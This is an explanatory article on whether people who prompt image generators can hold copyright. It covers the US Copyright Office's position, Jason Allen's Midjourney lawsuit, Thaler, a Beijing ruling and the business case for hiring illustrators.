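The Office's reasoning depends on who controls how an idea is expressed. Copyright has never covered ideas, and in the Office's view a prompt conveys ideas to a system that then determines how to express them. As an example, the Office wrote a prompt of more than 40 words, reproduced by The Art Newspaper (2025), for a cat in glasses and a robe that smokes a pipe and reads the Sunday paper in stormy weather. The model determined the cat's breed, pose and expression, and gave it a human hand to hold the newspaper, which the Office had not requested.

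Revising the prompt does not change the Office's conclusion. In a passage quoted by The National Law Review, the Office compares it to "re-rolling" the dice, which produces more results to choose from but gives no more control. Choosing the best result is then a kind of "authorship by adoption", which The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* likens to claiming copyright in something one has found. The Office does accept Jackson Pollock's drip paintings, despite the role of chance in them. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* quotes it as saying that the issue is "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome".

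One objection to the Copyright Office's position on prompting is that it asks much less of photographers. Under its manual, quoted in Authors Alliance's *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), if ten members of a photography club submit very similar pictures of the Washington Monument, taken on the same afternoon, staff will register all ten. The photographers didn't design the monument or the weather, and they don't own them. Courts protect only what the photographer decided, such as the angle and the timing, and a rival may photograph the monument from the same spot. A consistent rule might give people who prompt a similarly thin right in whatever they decided. The Office responds that it cannot find much that they decided in a generated picture.

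### Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen's case tests this answer. In 2022, his picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he made with Midjourney, won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair. "Art is dead, dude," he told The New York Times. "It's over. AI won. Humans lost." He then applied for a copyright as the picture's human author.

His application did not mention AI, but the Office had seen the news coverage and asked how he had made the picture. Allen said he had entered at least 624 prompts, chosen from the pictures Midjourney returned, corrected details in Photoshop and enlarged the result. He would not reveal the prompts, because that might be like "explaining a magic trick". The Office offered to register his own changes if he gave up any claim to the generated picture. He refused and sued in September 2024.

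Mind Matters' *Jason Allen’s Battle With AI Copyright Law* (2024) argues that Allen's 100 hours of work plainly deserve a copyright, unlike a sunset made with one prompt, which it agrees nobody owns. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, that effort alone does not earn a copyright. Allen also argues that his picture can hardly be "garden variety" when it "literally won a state art competition", according to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025). The government replies that it never called the picture unoriginal. It says that someone must have authored what is original in the picture, and that Allen did not.

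Allen's better argument is about accidents. In a 1951 case on engravings, a federal court remarked that if a clap of thunder makes a copyist's hand slip, he may adopt the result as his own. The government answers that this covers the copyist's own accidents, not someone else's expression. Allen also concedes that picking one shell on a beach may not make it your own work.

The U.S. Copyright Office supports its case with pictures that other people had made in Midjourney. One prompt asked for a happy white bunny with low ears. Of the four results, several had high ears, one was missing an ear, and one looked unhappy. Midjourney also warned in its instructions that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. These examples are good evidence about the tool but weaker evidence about Allen's picture, because he has not shown the Office his prompts.

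The most important part of the government's filing may be a footnote, which states that nothing suggests Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th, and that the case does not concern the models released since early 2025, which can edit a picture step by step. The footnote separates generating a new picture with each prompt from keeping some parts of a picture while changing others. The Copyright Office had already registered a work of the second kind, *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, on 30 January 2025. Kent Keirsey, who runs the AI company Invoke, made the picture entirely from generated material, selecting about 35 areas in turn and having the model redo each one while he kept the rest. He got a copyright in the selection and arrangement, whereas Allen got none for his 624 prompts. Mondaq's *The Copyright Office's Latest Guidance on AI and Copyrightability*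 adds that the Office acknowledged that its view of prompts could change if future tools give users more direct control.

Edward Lee, a law professor who runs the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World and filed a brief in Allen's support, doubts that this kind of selecting and editing can be separated from repeated prompting. He is right that an illustrator moves between them without noticing. The distinction is still worth keeping because it depends on what she controls rather than what she types.

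### Where the American cases stand

Allen's case is often confused with *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a system called the Creativity Machine and applied in 2019 to register a picture it had made. He named the machine as the only author and himself as the owner, according to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*. In March 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the Copyright Act requires a human author. It pointed out, among other things, that copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and that some rights pass to a widow or children. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear his appeal, which ended the case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

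The Thaler ruling does not decide whether a person who directs a machine can be an author, because Thaler claimed no human involvement and the appeals court expressly left that question open. Allen's case, before a federal judge in Colorado, raises it directly. Both sides had finished their written arguments by spring 2026, and the case was still pending in May, according to the latest reports, such as Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). A win might not bring Allen a copyright, because the judge is reviewing whether the Office acted reasonably, and the government argues that the judge could only order it to reconsider.

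Ankit Sahni's newer case may be harder for the Office. Sahni photographed a sunset over a building, had an AI program redo the photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, and sued in May 2026 after the Office refused to register the result. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) considers his facts possibly stronger than Allen's because he started from a picture he undoubtedly made. The Office could presumably ask him to give up any claim to the brushwork, but it is not clear how to separate that from his composition, since all of the brushwork is based on it.

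### A different answer in Beijing

Chinese courts have been more willing to recognise people who prompt AI as authors. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for Li, who had made a picture of a young woman with the image generator Stable Diffusion, against a blogger who had removed the picture's watermark and used it to illustrate a poem.

Li had entered about 150 prompt terms, many of them naming things to leave out, and had adjusted the terms and settings after seeing early versions. The court found that these choices showed his taste and judgement, which made him the author. It compared the generator to a camera, reasoning that better cameras require less work from the photographer, but a photograph is still protected if it reflects the photographer's ideas. The blogger had to apologise and pay 500 yuan, or about $70.

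The US Copyright Office would probably have called most of Li's terms ideas. But his method was also closer to making controlled choices than to leaving the picture to chance. Stable Diffusion starts each picture from random noise, and reusing the same noise and settings produces the same picture, so a user can change a single term and see its effect. Other Chinese courts have asked for proof of this kind of control. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect generated pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs because the designer could neither produce records of how the pictures had developed nor generate them again.

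### What ownership is worth to a firm

Allen complains that he has "no recourse" against people who copy his picture, according to BluPrint's *Lawsuit Copyright Refusal for AI-Generated Artwork*. A company that generates a picture from a prompt in the United States has the same problem, which can be a reason to pay a person to make the picture instead.

Suppose a toy company needs a character for a new range. An illustrator would charge $4,000 and sign over the copyright, while an AI model would cost almost nothing but leave the character unprotected. The company thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a rival would copy an unprotected character, which would cost it $60,000 in sales. The expected loss is $15,000, so the illustrator is cheaper. For a picture in the staff newsletter, the expected loss is zero, so the company doesn't need to hire an illustrator to secure the copyright.

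The company's third option is to generate the character, pay somebody $500 to rework it, as Allen did in Photoshop, and own the changes. A rival could legally copy the original image but may never have seen it. If the reworking prevents more than about three-quarters of the expected loss, this is cheaper than hiring the illustrator. The copyright rule then keeps a human in the process, but she is hired to finish a machine's picture, a job many designers already complain about.

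The rule helps some trades much more than others.

- Screenwriters gain the most, since a studio that filmed a generated script could not stop others from using the script.
- Film crews gain almost nothing. A studio owns the film as a whole even if AI made the backgrounds and lighting.
- Logo designers gain little, because trademark law protects a logo that a firm uses in trade, whoever or whatever drew it.
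- Programmers gain little when their employers run software on their own servers, because customers never receive the code and so cannot copy it.

Copyright can protect part of a comic that uses AI-generated pictures. The US Copyright Office cancelled its first registration of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* after learning that Kristina Kashtanova had made the pictures with Midjourney. It issued a new one covering the text and the arrangement of the pictures on the page. The publisher of a comic like this could stop someone from reprinting the book, but not from selling a single panel as a poster. A publisher that hopes to sell posters therefore has a reason to pay an artist.

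Firms can also keep quiet about using AI. An applicant has to tell the Copyright Office about any substantial AI-generated material, and a court can cancel the registration of someone who knowingly leaves it out. But copyright exists without registration, and a rival usually cannot tell how a picture was made. Allen was caught because he had boasted to a newspaper. As generated pictures become harder to recognise, the legal reason to hire an illustrator will depend more on firms' honesty and how carefully their lawyers check.

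Changes in the law could weaken it too. Stanford Law School's *Will AI Displace "Traditional" Artists?* (2023) includes one contributor's proposal for a "secondary copyright" for some generated work, which would last for a shorter time and might not allow owners to claim money. The same contributor suggested registering sophisticated prompts as if they were source code. The Copyright Office has since concluded that nobody has made a convincing case for new protection. If Congress still gave the toy company full rights in its generated character, the company would have no legal reason to spend the $4,000.
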